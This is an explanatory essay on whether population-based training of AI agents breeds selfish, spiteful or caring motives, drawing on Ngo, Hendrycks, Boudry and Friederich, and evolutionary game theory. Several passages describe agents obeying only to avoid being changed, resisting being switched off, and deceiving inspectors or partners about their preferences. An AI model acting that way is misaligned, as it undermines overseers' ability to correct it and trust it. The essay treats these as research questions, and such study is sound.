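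There are also outcomes between hiding the motivation and losing it. The agent might learn not to hoard when it runs a company but keep hoarding elsewhere, without intending to deceive anyone. Or it might still want resources but refuse to get them by fraud. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that motivations to reject options for "rogue" behaviour, such as a refusal to commit fraud, matter more for safely following instructions than an AI's long-term aims do.

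It is uncertain whether old motivations are harder to remove than new ones. The 2021 essay tentatively supports Ngo's view that they are, because later abilities may be built on top of the old motivations. But it also discusses the opposite possibility, that continued training simplifies what a network learned early and makes it easier to find and edit.

Watching the agent will not easily settle the matter. According to *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the central difficulty in giving an advanced AI safe motivations is that developers cannot safely and directly test whether they have succeeded. If the chief executive is waiting for more power, the most direct test is to give it that power, but by then it is too late to act on a bad result.

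### Training obedience inside the population

If brief later training cannot be relied on to change agents' core motivations, developers have to influence those motivations earlier. Ngo proposes teaching agents to obey humans during the long stage in the simulated world. Humans, or characters that represent them, would give the agents instructions, with a large reward for obeying and a large penalty for disobeying. In *Shaping safer goals*, the introduction to the series that includes this essay, Ngo describes all the techniques proposed in the series as speculative brainstorming.

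The instructions should often conflict with what the agents already want. If humans only told agents to gather food, a greedy agent would look obedient. Telling it to throw food away or abandon a useful ally would distinguish obedience from greed. Ngo suggests including some instructions that people would never want an AI to carry out in reality, so that the rewarded actions have only obedience in common. It should also be very clear that the instructions come from humans. Ngo argues that evolution never got people to care directly about spreading their genes because the concept was too abstract for their motivational systems to acquire easily.

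One reader objected in the comments that the chief executive problem applies here too. An agent that already wants to survive and gather resources could learn that obedience helps it do both, which by Ngo's own reasoning is easier than acquiring a new motivation. Ngo agreed that this was a concern but replied that obedience training could start perhaps 20% of the way through training, whereas training as a chief executive might start 99% of the way through, when motivations are much more firmly established. Ngo added that instructions can push directly against an agent's existing motivations, which is much harder to arrange in a chief executive's job.

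Timing helps only if obedience training starts before the agent has strong motivations of its own. Instructions that conflict with hoarding help less against a patient hoarder than a short-sighted one. If throwing away 10 berries today earns 50 tomorrow, both an obedient agent and a patient hoarder will throw them away. The reward for obedience would have to be worthless to the hoarder, such as a training signal that brings it nothing inside its world. The hoarder would then disobey, and training could correct it, unless the hoarder knew enough about training to obey in order to avoid being changed.

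Another reader pointed out that if agents obey a voice from the sky, other agents in the population can gain by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food". Training will then favour agents that ignore any instruction not in exactly the usual form, and such agents might also ignore a real person who phrases a request differently. The same reader worried that an agent might obey only because it expects to die otherwise, and stop obeying once it leaves the simulation and the threat is gone.

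In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) also warns that agents may follow instructions only to acquire resources, and that a population might learn to cooperate among its own members but not with humans, much as humans might not be very cooperative with aliens. The version of the proposal he assesses includes using tools to inspect the finished agent's internal workings. Hubinger thinks this could well catch a non-deceptive agent that has learned the wrong goal, but probably not one that is trying to deceive the inspectors.

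In the follow-up essay, Ngo suggests changing the structure of the population so that agents are rewarded for obedience without constant human instructions. One agent, the planner, receives detailed instructions for a task that is too complicated to do alone. A second agent, the worker, receives the same reward but gets only short commands from the planner. The instructions change partway through, so the worker has to keep listening. The worker is also paired with many planners so that it doesn't learn the quirks of just one. Across a wide enough range of tasks, a worker that pursued any goal of its own would sometimes do worse than one that only obeyed.

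It is hard to make the range of tasks wide enough. The 2021 essay gives the example of agents told to build towers and agents told to take them down. Although the tasks are opposites, levers, pulleys and teammates help with both, so alternating between the tasks would not discourage a motivation to acquire such things. Designers would have to guess which unwanted motivations might arise and create situations in which each one fails. Ngo also acknowledges that workers might learn to obey other artificial agents instead of humans.

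### Language models learned from people first

The most capable AI systems developed in a different order from the one Ngo envisaged. Language models first learned to predict human writing, and developers then trained them with rewards. After that, some also learned from other agents. Amplify Partners' *Self-play and autocurricula in the age of agents* describes SPIRAL, a method in which language models learn competitive games through self-play.

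Some early signs suggested that systems trained on text might come first. Hubinger noted in 2020 that reinforcement learning in complex simulated worlds could be far more expensive than language modelling. The 2021 essay predicted that populations starting from scratch would fall behind systems that could draw on existing human writing. Ngo said that the language model GPT-3 came closest to his two-stage picture of any AI system at the time, though he was unsure whether it was useful to say that it had motivations.

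This order changes what Ngo's argument implies. If the dispositions that training reinforces longest are the hardest to remove, a language model's deepest dispositions should come from human text. Training among other agents now comes late, like the chief executive's job training in the example, so it may redirect or cover up existing dispositions more than it adds new ones. A much longer multi-agent stage would change this. Ngo's reply about starting obedience training early also assumes that what matters is how much training came before.

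Ngo's later work no longer depends on simulated populations. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that AGI trained like today's most capable models could learn to act deceptively, and discuss how hard it is to fine-tune pretrained models to pursue the right goals. In the interview with Filan, Ngo recommends solving the problem for a single agent first, without counting on "messy multi-agent dynamics" to make things go well.

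Ngo keeps part of the earlier argument in the same interview. He says that the environment in which humans evolved made them especially good at gathering resources, expanding into new areas and fighting, and less specialised in mathematics or economics. He hopes that AI systems will overtake humans at useful work such as research before they overtake them at seeking power. This hope is about abilities, and a system that is better at research than at gaining power could still want power.

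## The view that competition selects for selfish, domineering or spiteful agents

Ngo's argument is about what training reinforces within one agent. Competition also determines which agents people keep and copy. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that this process will favour selfish AI systems even if nobody sets out to build them.

### From variation to selfishness

Hendrycks starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated. None of them mentions genes or living things, and Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three:

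1. Variation: AI agents differ in their goals, their abilities and the rules they follow.
2. Retention: new agents resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, adapt and imitate what already works.
3. Differential success: some kinds of agent spread more than others.

Two further premises lead from natural selection to selfish AI. One is that selection tends to favour whatever helps an agent spread, including at others' expense. Suppose two companies use sales agents that differ in only one instruction. The first agent must never break the law, while the second only has to avoid getting caught. The second can use every legal tactic the first can, plus some illegal ones, so it will tend to sell more, and other companies will copy it. Similarly, an agent that a company cannot easily switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off.

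The other premise is that people have little freedom to choose better-behaved agents, because a company that insists on them loses business to one that doesn't. Hendrycks argues that competition mostly determines what developers select, so he sees little use in distinguishing their deliberate selection from natural selection.

Evolution has also produced cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that the usual causes of cooperation would protect people. He argues that returning favours makes sense only while both sides have something to offer, and that AI systems that favoured their relatives would favour one another.

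### Breeding and running wild

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, or for which traits. Dog breeding also meets them, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from reproducing, while others are fierce because their breeders wanted fierce dogs.

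Evolution can therefore be more or less Darwinian. In the most Darwinian cases, small random changes pass from parents to offspring and nobody steers the process. AI development is less Darwinian because engineers make large, deliberate changes, companies borrow from competitors, and people decide which systems to release. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral once it escapes that control. Domesticated AI can still be dangerous, since an army could select for lethal systems. Boudry and Friederich would share Hendrycks's fears if AI systems went feral and competed for resources over many generations.

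There is some evidence that blind selection works this way in software. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes Tierra, a simulation in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time without human oversight. It has produced parasites, parasites of parasites, and deception.

It is harder to say whether market competition is more like breeding or natural selection in the wild. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became safer while airlines competed, because passengers wanted safety and regulators demanded it. They concede that AI can fail in many more ways than an aircraft or a nuclear reactor, and that its developers understand its workings less well. They reply that breeders also worked for centuries without understanding inheritance, though they mention that breeders' potatoes often turned out to be poisonous. Breeders select for what they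 can see, and an AI company similarly selects for what shows up in its tests and sales, so an agent that only seems helpful may do as well as one that is helpful.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels raise another objection, which Boudry discusses. Breeders select animals for traits such as milk or fur, which hardly affect whether people can control them, but developers select AI for intelligence, which does affect it. Selection also continues after release. A company may prefer docile systems, but a social media platform may then favour those that hold users' attention, and criminals may favour those that are good at attacking.

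Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control, and that selection by many breeders with different tastes is still selective breeding. The chess example is weak, because a program that can only choose chess moves has no opportunity to escape control. The second reply is better, because even if selection by criminals produced dangerous agents, they would have the traits that criminals want, which need not include a drive to dominate.

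Selection today may even favour submissive agents over domineering ones. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive and inclined to flatter its users. This could change if AI systems design their successors. According to *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), people will at first decide which systems get computing power, but the traits of later systems will also depend on how well earlier ones designed and spread their descendants. Boudry and Friederich think that such systems would plan their own evolution, so selection would not be blind, but this doesn't tell us what goals they would plan for.

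Even real natural selection need not produce purely selfish agents. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a model in which selection can favour a mixture of aligned and self-directed behaviour, because alignment is a hedge against risks that affect a whole lineage at once. For example, self-directed copies of an AI might triple in a calm year but shrink to a tenth of their number in a year when people crack down on them, while aligned copies hold steady in both. Over one year of each kind, an entirely self-directed lineage shrinks to 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 of its original size, and an entirely aligned one stays at 1. A lineage that starts each year with half of each type grows to 2 × 0.55 = 1.1.

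A training population is domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense, because the program copies agents by a rule the designers wrote. Whether competition within the population favours selfish or spiteful behaviour therefore depends on that rule and on what the agents can do to one another.

### Selfish effects and selfish motives

Biologists classify social behaviour by its effect on fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring. They call behaviour altruistic if it lowers the actor's fitness and raises someone else's, whatever the actor's motive. Vampire bats that give blood to hungry companions may lose no fitness in the long run if those companions later return the favour, in which case the giving is not altruistic. Similarly, a person may help a stranger purely out of concern and gain a good reputation that raises their own fitness overall. The motive is then unselfish, but the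 help is not altruistic in the biologist's sense.

Hendrycks defines selfishness by an AI's effects, so an AI that automates a job and leaves people unemployed can be behaving selfishly even if it has no idea what a human is. If his argument succeeds, it shows which behaviours will spread, but it is much weaker evidence of what the agents want. Boudry and Friederich warn against inferring selfish motives from selfish effects. Describing a cocker spaniel's genes as "selfishly" manipulating breeders by giving the dog floppy ears tells us nothing about the dog's character. Boudry and Friederich would call an AI that understands its own situation selfish if its continued existence were one of its unconditional goals.

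Spite has the same two meanings. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* distinguishes evolutionary spite, which concerns effects on fitness, from functional or psychological spite. In the evolutionary sense, a spiteful act must harm the actor as well as the victim. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, show that many supposed examples don't meet this definition. An animal that defends more territory than it needs spends extra effort, but it may still benefit overall because its offspring then face fewer competitors, so Patel and colleagues classify this as selfishness. In their models, true spite can evolve only if animals direct the harm at those less closely related to them.

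### Four routes to spite

For AI, the psychological meaning matters more. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines spite as a terminal preference for frustrating others' preferences, at least under some conditions. An agent may be spiteful towards everyone, those who have wronged it, or members of a particular group. An agent that punishes cheats only to stop them cheating is not spiteful. Macé and colleagues worry that spite would make destructive conflicts more likely, because a spiteful agent values its opponent's losses, which partly make up for its own.

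They describe four ways in which training could produce spite.

First, spite can serve as a commitment device. Suppose two foragers want a berry patch worth 4 points, and each would lose 5 points in a fight. A forager that cares only about berries has no reason to fight, because even winning would leave it a point worse off. Its rival can therefore take the patch safely. But if the rival knows the forager enjoys ruining other foragers' harvests, it may stay away, and the spiteful forager gets 4 points without a fight. This works only if the rival can recognise the spite and respond to it. It also fails badly when two spiteful foragers meet, because both end up worse off if they fight.

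Spite can also be a direct proxy for reward. If training keeps whichever agent scores highest, lowering the others' scores improves an agent's chances of being kept, even if the others never learn who did it.

A model could also acquire these motivations by imitating people. People often retaliate when they gain nothing from it, and a model trained on their behaviour may do the same. Negotiators also tend to overestimate how much one side's gain is the other's loss, so a model that imitates them could learn to treat a partner as a rival.

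The last route is faulty generalisation, in which an agent extends a useful response to situations where it is useless or excessive. Suppose agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. If nobody betrays anyone during training, the punishment is never carried out, so nothing in training makes it milder. Human revenge may have a similar history. It plausibly evolved to deter attackers, but a review cited by Macé and colleagues found that people do not seem to consider deterrence when deciding how to take revenge.

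Only the commitment device depends on others adjusting to the agent. Imitation can produce spite in a model that has never trained with another agent, so finding spite in an agent would not show that a co-adapting population caused it.

### When harming a rival pays

The case for spite as a proxy for reward rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose that n agents have 10 points each, and that one of them can give up 1 point to destroy 3 of a single rival's. Under selection on absolute score, this never pays, because the agent falls from 10 to 9 however many rivals it has. Under relative selection, which here means comparing an agent's score with the average of the others, the rival's loss also counts. The average of the other n − 1 agents falls by 3/(n − 1), so the agent's relative score changes by

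−1 + 3/(n − 1)

| Agents | Harmer's score | Average of the others | Gain from harming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 7 | +2 |
| 3 | 9 | 8.5 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 9.25 | −0.25 |
| 11 | 9 | 9.7 | −0.7 |

With two agents, the attack puts the agent ahead. With four, the agent's relative position doesn't change, and with more it falls behind, because the bystanders keep all their points. In general, an attack that takes c points from the agent and h from one rival puts the agent ahead when h/c is greater than n − 1, where n is the number of agents.

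*Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) gives the biological version of this idea. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, selection prevents a rare alternative from spreading. John Maynard Smith had defined this for an infinite population, in which no individual can noticeably lower the average payoff. Schaffer extended the definition to finite populations and found that an individual following a stable strategy acts both to raise its own payoff and to lower its competitors' payoffs. This effect is stronger in smaller populations. Schaffer called the behaviour "spiteful", in quotation marks, but by Patel and colleagues' criterion it is selfish if it leaves the individual with an advantage overall.

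Relative selection can also make agents refuse compromises. If two countries dividing land worth 10 points go to war, each loses 2 points and has an even chance of winning all the land, so war is worth 5 − 2 = 3 points to each on average. A country concerned only with its own payoff accepts any share of at least 3. But war leaves the two countries level on average, so a country that wants to do better than its neighbour rejects any share below 5. Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, applied Schaffer's concept to small groups of players, such as neighbouring countries, and found that it widens the range of peaceful divisions that players reject in favour of violence.

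A large population does not always remove the incentive to harm rivals. An agent that could give up 1 point to take 3 from every rival at once, for example by poisoning a shared well, would gain 2 points relative to each of them, however many there were. Population size also matters less if selection compares agents in pairs. Morgan and Steiglitz showed in 2003 that spite can evolve when selection depends on local outcomes. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes their model, which subtracts a fraction β of the opponent's payoff from an agent's own. β ranges from 0 to 1 and measures the degree of spite. Giving up 1 point to take 3 from the opponent then changes the agent's result by −1 + 3β, which is positive whenever β exceeds one third. A program that lets two agents play and then replaces the loser with a copy of the winner creates much the same incentive,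 even in a population of thousands.

Rewarding only the top agent can have a similar effect. Suppose that of ten agents, the leader has 50 points, the runner-up 49 and the rest 30 each. If the runner-up gives up 1 point to make the leader lose 3, it wins by 48 to 47. If each agent were instead scored by its margin over the average of the others, the same attack would lower the runner-up's score by two thirds of a point.

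### Scoring agents without rewarding harm

Macé and colleagues suggest selecting interacting agents on absolute performance. An agent that gives up a point to hurt a rival then simply has one point fewer. Ordinary reinforcement learning already works this way if an agent's reward counts only its own points.

Absolute selection is harder to apply when a program replaces some agents with copies of others. If the population size is fixed, copying the best members means ranking them. Population-based training does this, which can reward sabotage once members can lower one another's scores. Keeping every agent that reaches a fixed score would avoid ranking, but in a co-adapting population the same score may become easier or harder to reach as the opponents change.

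In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld proposes a way to rank strategies submitted to tournaments for games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma without giving participants an incentive to harm their opponents. Organisers could in principle pay participants in proportion to their points, but this would reward people merely for entering, so most tournaments honour the top-ranked strategies instead. A participant then benefits from pushing an opponent down the ranking.

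Oesterheld's solution is to divide the participants into groups A and B. Each strategy in A plays only against those in B, and the organisers rank the two groups separately. A strategy never plays against those it is ranked with, so an opponent's loss doesn't improve its rank. The same division could work in a training population if the program also copied agents only within their own group.

This arrangement makes each score a less reliable guide to the strategy's quality, because with 40 participants each strategy meets about 20 opponents instead of 39. Spectators might also combine the two rankings to name an overall winner, which would restore some of the incentive to hurt opponents. Oesterheld guesses that this problem is minor in simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments, where a strategy has few ways to hurt an opponent without lowering its own score much, and larger in more complex games.

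Changing how agents are compared does not help if harm earns points within the game. In capture the flag, tagging an opponent helps an agent's own team win, so agents have a reason to do it under any sensible scoring rule. For such cases, Macé and colleagues suggest replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, or giving agents some reward for benefiting others. Spite as a commitment device would also still pay off under absolute scoring, because the forager that frightens off its rival gets more berries.

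The incentive to harm rivals in the worked example comes from the scoring rule and the opportunity to do harm, and it would be the same if the rivals' policies were frozen. An experiment that compares a competitive, co-adapting population with a solitary agent therefore couldn't show whether competition or co-adaptation caused a difference in motivation. Separating the two would also require co-adapting agents scored on absolute performance rather than rank, and agents ranked against rivals with frozen policies.

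### From harming rivals to wanting to

Suppose relative selection has produced an agent that reliably attacks its rivals. It may hit whatever is nearby out of habit, attack only to improve its ranking, have a drive to be ahead, or be spiteful. All four kinds of agent could earn the same reward in training.

Spite differs from a drive to be ahead, though the two are easily confused. Once an agent has a lead that nobody can overtake, it can leave the others alone if it only wants to win, but a spiteful agent still gains by hurting them. Spite also differs from a drive to lower others' scores, which is what competitive training rewards. A spiteful agent wants to stop others from getting what they want, and a rival may want to lose. An agent that has only learned to lower scores will then help the rival by taking its points, while a spiteful agent that understands the situation will give it more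 points.

Like a drive to hoard, spite is most likely to develop where it rarely harms the agent itself. In a long series of duels, harming the other player almost always helps, so a general urge to do so has little downside. In capture the flag, each agent also has a teammate, whom it would be a mistake to harm. A population that mixes partners with rivals, or small groups with large ones, gives agents more reason to check whether harming another agent will help them. If they become spiteful at all, they may direct their spite at a particular kind of agent. Human spite seems to follow this pattern. Macé and colleagues report that a wish to harm people in general is rare, while a wish to punish wrongdoers is found everywhere.

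If what an agent learns early in training shapes its final goals, two further things have to happen before harmful behaviour becomes a lasting motive. Training first has to give the agent an aim such as harming others in certain circumstances. That aim then has to survive when the agent's various early aims settle into a more coherent goal. If the order of training matters little, the outcome depends instead on the reward and on which solutions neural networks learn most easily. An agent trained to be the top scorer might then come to value beating others because that is a natural way to understand its reward.

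Macé and colleagues are not confident that developers could reduce spite in a system whose goals have otherwise gone wrong. They say they might abandon this work if, for example, networks trained extensively in mixed-motive games did not form aims that depend on whether others get what they want.

Schaffer's result cannot settle this, because it describes which behaviour survives selection, not what produces that behaviour inside an agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists two relevant questions as largely unanswered: whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance, and whether such effects persist after further training or on unfamiliar tasks.

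## The view that interdependence selects for concern for others

A forager known to enjoy ruining other foragers' harvests may keep its berry patch without a fight, because its rivals adjust to what it wants. Concern for others can benefit a forager in the same way. Suppose two foragers catch deer by driving them towards each other. If one visibly cares about its partner's catch, the partner can count on it to work hard, which makes the partner's own work more productive. Economists and biologists have worked out mathematically when such concern spreads and when it dies out.

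### Preferences that spread because they pay

Traditional evolutionary game theory models individuals as if they were programmed with strategies, and studies which strategies spread. In 1992 the economists Güth and Yaari instead modeled individuals as inheriting preferences, a method now called the indirect evolutionary approach. In the short run, individuals choose whatever action best satisfies their preferences. In the long run, preferences spread according to the material payoff they bring, such as food or offspring, whether or not the individuals care about that payoff.

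Concern for a partner can be genuine even though it spread only because it brought more food to those who felt it. Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, adds that preferences guide individuals even in completely new situations, whereas a strategy only describes behaviour.

### Working out the stable amount of concern

The standard example is a game for two players, who each choose how much effort to make. A player who makes effort x while the partner makes effort y gets the material payoff

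x(m + ky − x)

Here m is the basic return on effort, and the burden of effort grows with its square. k measures how the partner's effort changes the return on one's own. It is positive for the deer hunters, because each one's work makes the other's more productive, and negative for two people fishing in the same lake, because each leaves fewer fish for the other.

In these models, each player maximises their own payoff plus *a* times their partner's. A positive *a* means concern, zero means selfishness, and a negative *a* means spite. Bester and Güth's *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?* (1994) compared selfishness with concern and found that the outcome depends on the kind of interaction. Later papers, including Possajennikov's *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, also allowed for spite.

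To find the stable value of a, start with what a player does. Someone with weight a chooses x to maximise

x(m + ky − x) + a·y(m + kx − y)

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives

m + ky − 2x + aky = 0, so x = (m + (1 + a)ky)/2

Now let a newcomer with weight b enter a population in which everyone else has weight a, and suppose that players can see each other's weights. The newcomer's partner responds by the same rule, so each extra unit of effort by the newcomer changes the partner's effort by (1 + a)k/2. Taking this response into account, the effort that would earn the newcomer the highest material payoff satisfies

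m + ky − 2x + kx·(1 + a)k/2 = 0

The effort that the newcomer actually chooses satisfies

m + ky − 2x + bky = 0

These conditions agree when by = (1 + a)kx/2. The weight a is stable only if no newcomer can do better with a different one, so the best b must be a itself. Both players then make the same effort, x and y cancel, and

a = (1 + a)k/2, so a = k/(2 − k)

For deer hunters with k = 0.5, the stable weight is one third, so each hunter counts the other's payoff a third as much as their own. For fishers with k = −0.5, the weight is −0.2, which is mild spite.

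The following payoffs show how these preferences begin to spread in a selfish population. The basic return m is 6 for the hunters and 10 for the fishers, so that selfish pairs earn the same in both games.

| Material payoff | Deer hunters, newcomer's weight 1/3 | Fishers, newcomer's weight −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each of two selfish players | 16 | 16 |
| Newcomer with a selfish partner who can see its weight | 16.07 | 16.07 |
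| That selfish partner | 16.74 | 15.58 |
| Newcomer with a selfish partner who cannot see its weight | 15.89 | 15.96 |
| Each of two players with the newcomer's weight | 16.88 | 15.63 |

The caring hunter works harder than a selfish one would, which leads its partner to work harder too, and it ends up with slightly more than 16. The spiteful fisher takes more fish, and its partner responds by taking fewer. Each newcomer gains only because its partner knows what it wants and responds to that.

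The caring hunter earns less than its selfish partner, 16.07 against 16.74, but concern still spreads. Caring hunters are rare at first, so selfish hunters nearly always meet one another and earn only 16. A training program that compared the two partners directly and copied the one that earned more would keep the selfish hunter, so selecting on relative payoff can remove concern even from a game that rewards it.

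Whether concern is favoured depends on whether one player's effort makes the other's more or less worthwhile. Interdependence alone does not favour it, because the fishers depend on each other as much as the hunters do. Even among hunters, the stable amount of concern is lower than would be best for everyone. They would earn 18 each if both cared about their partner as much as about themselves.

### Hidden preferences and clever mimics

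If players can't see each other's preferences, the newcomer's weight no longer changes what its partner does. The term kx·(1 + a)k/2 disappears, so the best weight is zero. The caring newcomer still works harder, but its partner doesn't, so the newcomer earns 15.89 and concern dies out, as does spite. Possajennikov found that only selfish preferences are stable in this case, and Alger describes a much more general version for large populations with random pairing.

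When preferences are visible, individuals can also treat caring and selfish partners differently. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (Salahshour and Couzin, 2025) simulates this in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose mutual cooperation earns each player 4.5 points, mutual defection earns each 1, and a player who defects on a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Each agent gives its partner's payoff a weight of d and its own a weight of 1 − d.

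An agent with d = 0.15 values mutual cooperation at 4.5 and cheating a cooperator at only 0.85 × 5 = 4.25, so it cooperates with cooperators. Against a defector, it values cooperating at 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 and defecting at 1, so it defects. With d below 0.1 it would always defect, and with d above 0.2 it would always cooperate. In the simulations, cooperation could spread because moderately caring agents withheld it from selfish ones. They reciprocated without being programmed to, because a small amount of concern made reciprocating the best response.

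But an agent that gains from seeming to care may be able to fake it. In Heller and Mohlin (2019), *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, agents can evolve greater cleverness, which lowers their payoff but sometimes lets them deceive less clever partners about their preferences and intentions. Cooperation that tempts players to cheat is then stable only if the gain from cheating is less than the payoff lost to cleverness divided by the chance of fooling a naive partner. For example, if the cleverness needed lowers an agent's payoff by 0.2 points and fools a naive partner half the time, the threshold is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Cooperation survives if cheating gains 0.3 points but not if it gains 0.5. This result may overstate how stable cooperation is, because Heller and Mohlin assume that equally clever agents see each other's preferences perfectly.

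Agents may also follow a fixed rule instead of having preferences. A selfish fisher loses out to a spiteful one because it responds to the other's spite, but a fisher that always makes the same effort can't be exploited this way. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, adds such rules to the model and finds that k/(2 − k) is no longer the only stable outcome. If working out the best response is penalized even slightly more than following a rule, the only stable strategy in a single game is to make the effort that two selfish players would make.

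Preferences became useful again when agents played several games and were penalized for each separate rule. In simulations with populations of ten agents and two games, a large enough penalty per rule led agents to adopt one weight for both games. This weight was positive when games with k = 0.5 and k = −0.5 were equally common. When one game had k = −0.75 and the other k = 0.05, agents became spiteful even if the first game made up only about a tenth of play.

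The same trade-off applies to the hoarding forager, which benefits from a drive when the effort of working out each case outweighs the benefit of doing so. A fixed level of effort is much like a habit, while a weight on the partner's payoff works like a drive because it carries over to other games. A varied population should therefore be more likely than a single repeated game to produce general concern, but it may equally produce general spite.

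### Meeting one's own kind

Concern-like behaviour can spread even when preferences are hidden, as long as similar individuals meet more often than they would by chance. Biologists have long known that such assortment favours helping among relatives, who often share the genes that make them help. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) asked which preferences assortment favours when evolution acts on preferences and individuals cannot see each other's.

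They measure assortment by a number σ, the chance that a rare newcomer meets another newcomer of the same type. It is zero if a very large population pairs its members at random, and one half in their model of siblings who each inherit their values from one parent. The stable preferences take the form

u(x, y) = (1 − κ)·π(x, y) + κ·π(x, x)

where π(x, y) is the material payoff from playing x against y, and κ is the degree of morality. The first term is the individual's actual payoff. The second is the payoff the individual would get if the partner did the same thing. Alger and Weibull call someone with these preferences *Homo moralis*, and prove that evolution favours κ = σ.

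This follows from what newcomers can earn. A rare type that plays z in a population playing x meets its own kind with probability σ and everyone else with probability 1 − σ. Its average payoff is therefore

(1 − σ)·π(z, x) + σ·π(z, z)

This is exactly what a *Homo moralis* with κ = σ already maximises, so no newcomer can find a better action.

Alger and Weibull apply this to a prisoner's dilemma in which each player earns 5 points if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator 2. Players with κ up to one quarter always defect, so a little assortment may make no difference to behaviour. Players with κ of at least two thirds always cooperate, and those in between cooperate some of the time. Siblings, with κ = 0.5, would cooperate two thirds of the time.

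*Homo moralis* does not necessarily care about anyone else. Suppose two people meet at a narrow door. If one goes first and the other waits, the first gets 2 points and the second gets 1. If both try to go first or both wait, neither gets anything. In a country where the locals always try to go first, a selfish visitor waits, because 1 point is better than none. A visitor who cares about others also waits, and in both cases the local gets 2 points. A visitor with κ = 1 tosses a coin to decide whether to go or wait, because that would be the best rule if everybody followed it, and the local then gets only 1 point on average.

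Assortment can therefore produce cooperation without a social preference. In the deer hunt, *Homo moralis* and someone who cares about their partner would behave identically if κ and a were equal. To tell them apart, an experimenter would need a situation like the one at the door, where the action that would be best if everyone took it is different from the action that helps the person who is there.

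### Choosing partners and adjusting to them

Individuals who can choose whom to deal with may create assortment themselves. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, Wang and Wu (2026) let agents leave a partner whenever they and a new partner would both be better off together. Purely selfish agents can lose out because they get stuck in arrangements where the pair earns less than it could. An agent that cares only about the pair's total payoff is as content with a 9-to-1 split of 10 points as with an equal one, so a selfish partner can take the 9.

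When preferences are visible, agents can succeed by insisting first on the highest total payoff and then on as much of it as possible for themselves. They find one another and divide the total equally. But when preferences are hidden, these agents can't tell whether a promising new partner is an impostor. Wang and Wu find that a more parochial type still does well. Its members value only interactions with their own type, and they maximise the total payoff in those interactions. Partner choice can thus favour agents that are generous within their group and indifferent to everyone outside it.

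Repeated interaction can also select for concern for others, because a partner has time to learn. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, simulated pairs that repeatedly chose whether to give up 1 point to give the other player 2. Between games, each player tried small changes to its strategy. A selfish learner kept changes that raised its own payoff. Another type of learner tried to raise the pair's total when the two payoffs were similar and to reduce the gap when they were not.

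Two selfish learners ended up cooperating in only about 6% of runs, and most pairs settled on mutual defection. If just one of the two was the other type, nearly all pairs ended up cooperating. That learner starts by cooperating occasionally, even though this lowers its own reward, because it raises the pair's total reward. It then learns to cooperate depending on what its partner does, so the selfish partner also gets more reward by cooperating.

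When McAvoy and colleagues let learning rules evolve, selfish learning was often unstable, but only if learning rules changed much more slowly than strategies. If both changed at a similar pace, selfish learning won, because the partner had too little time to respond before selection acted on the result.

### Evolving a reward for other agents' apples

These models assume agents that already have preferences or learning rules of a given form. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) tested a similar idea in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, using neural networks that had to learn to move, gather apples and deal with one another. The agents played two games in groups of five drawn from a population of 50.

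In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, but waste builds up in a separate body of water and stops them from growing. An agent has to leave the field to clean the water, which earns nothing, while the others pick the apples. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, and not at all once a patch is bare. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but the group gets more if everyone holds back. An apple is worth 1 point in both games. Agents can also give up 1 point to fine another agent 50, so they can punish free riders.

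Training ran on two timescales. On the fast timescale, reinforcement learning adjusted each agent's policy to maximise its points from the game plus an internal reward. A small neural network, called the reward network, calculated the internal reward from how many points each of the five players had recently earned. Depending on the network's weights, other agents' success could raise an agent's internal reward, lower it or have no effect. On the slow timescale, population-based training copied and varied the reward networks. Selection counted only points from the game, so an agent could not survive just by giving itself a large internal reward.

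Wang and colleagues compared grouping agents at random with assortative matching, which ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those with similar ranks. In Cleanup, the ranking depended on how much time an agent spent cleaning. In Harvest, agents ranked as more cooperative if they earned less than the group average, a rougher measure that would also favour an agent that was bad at picking apples.

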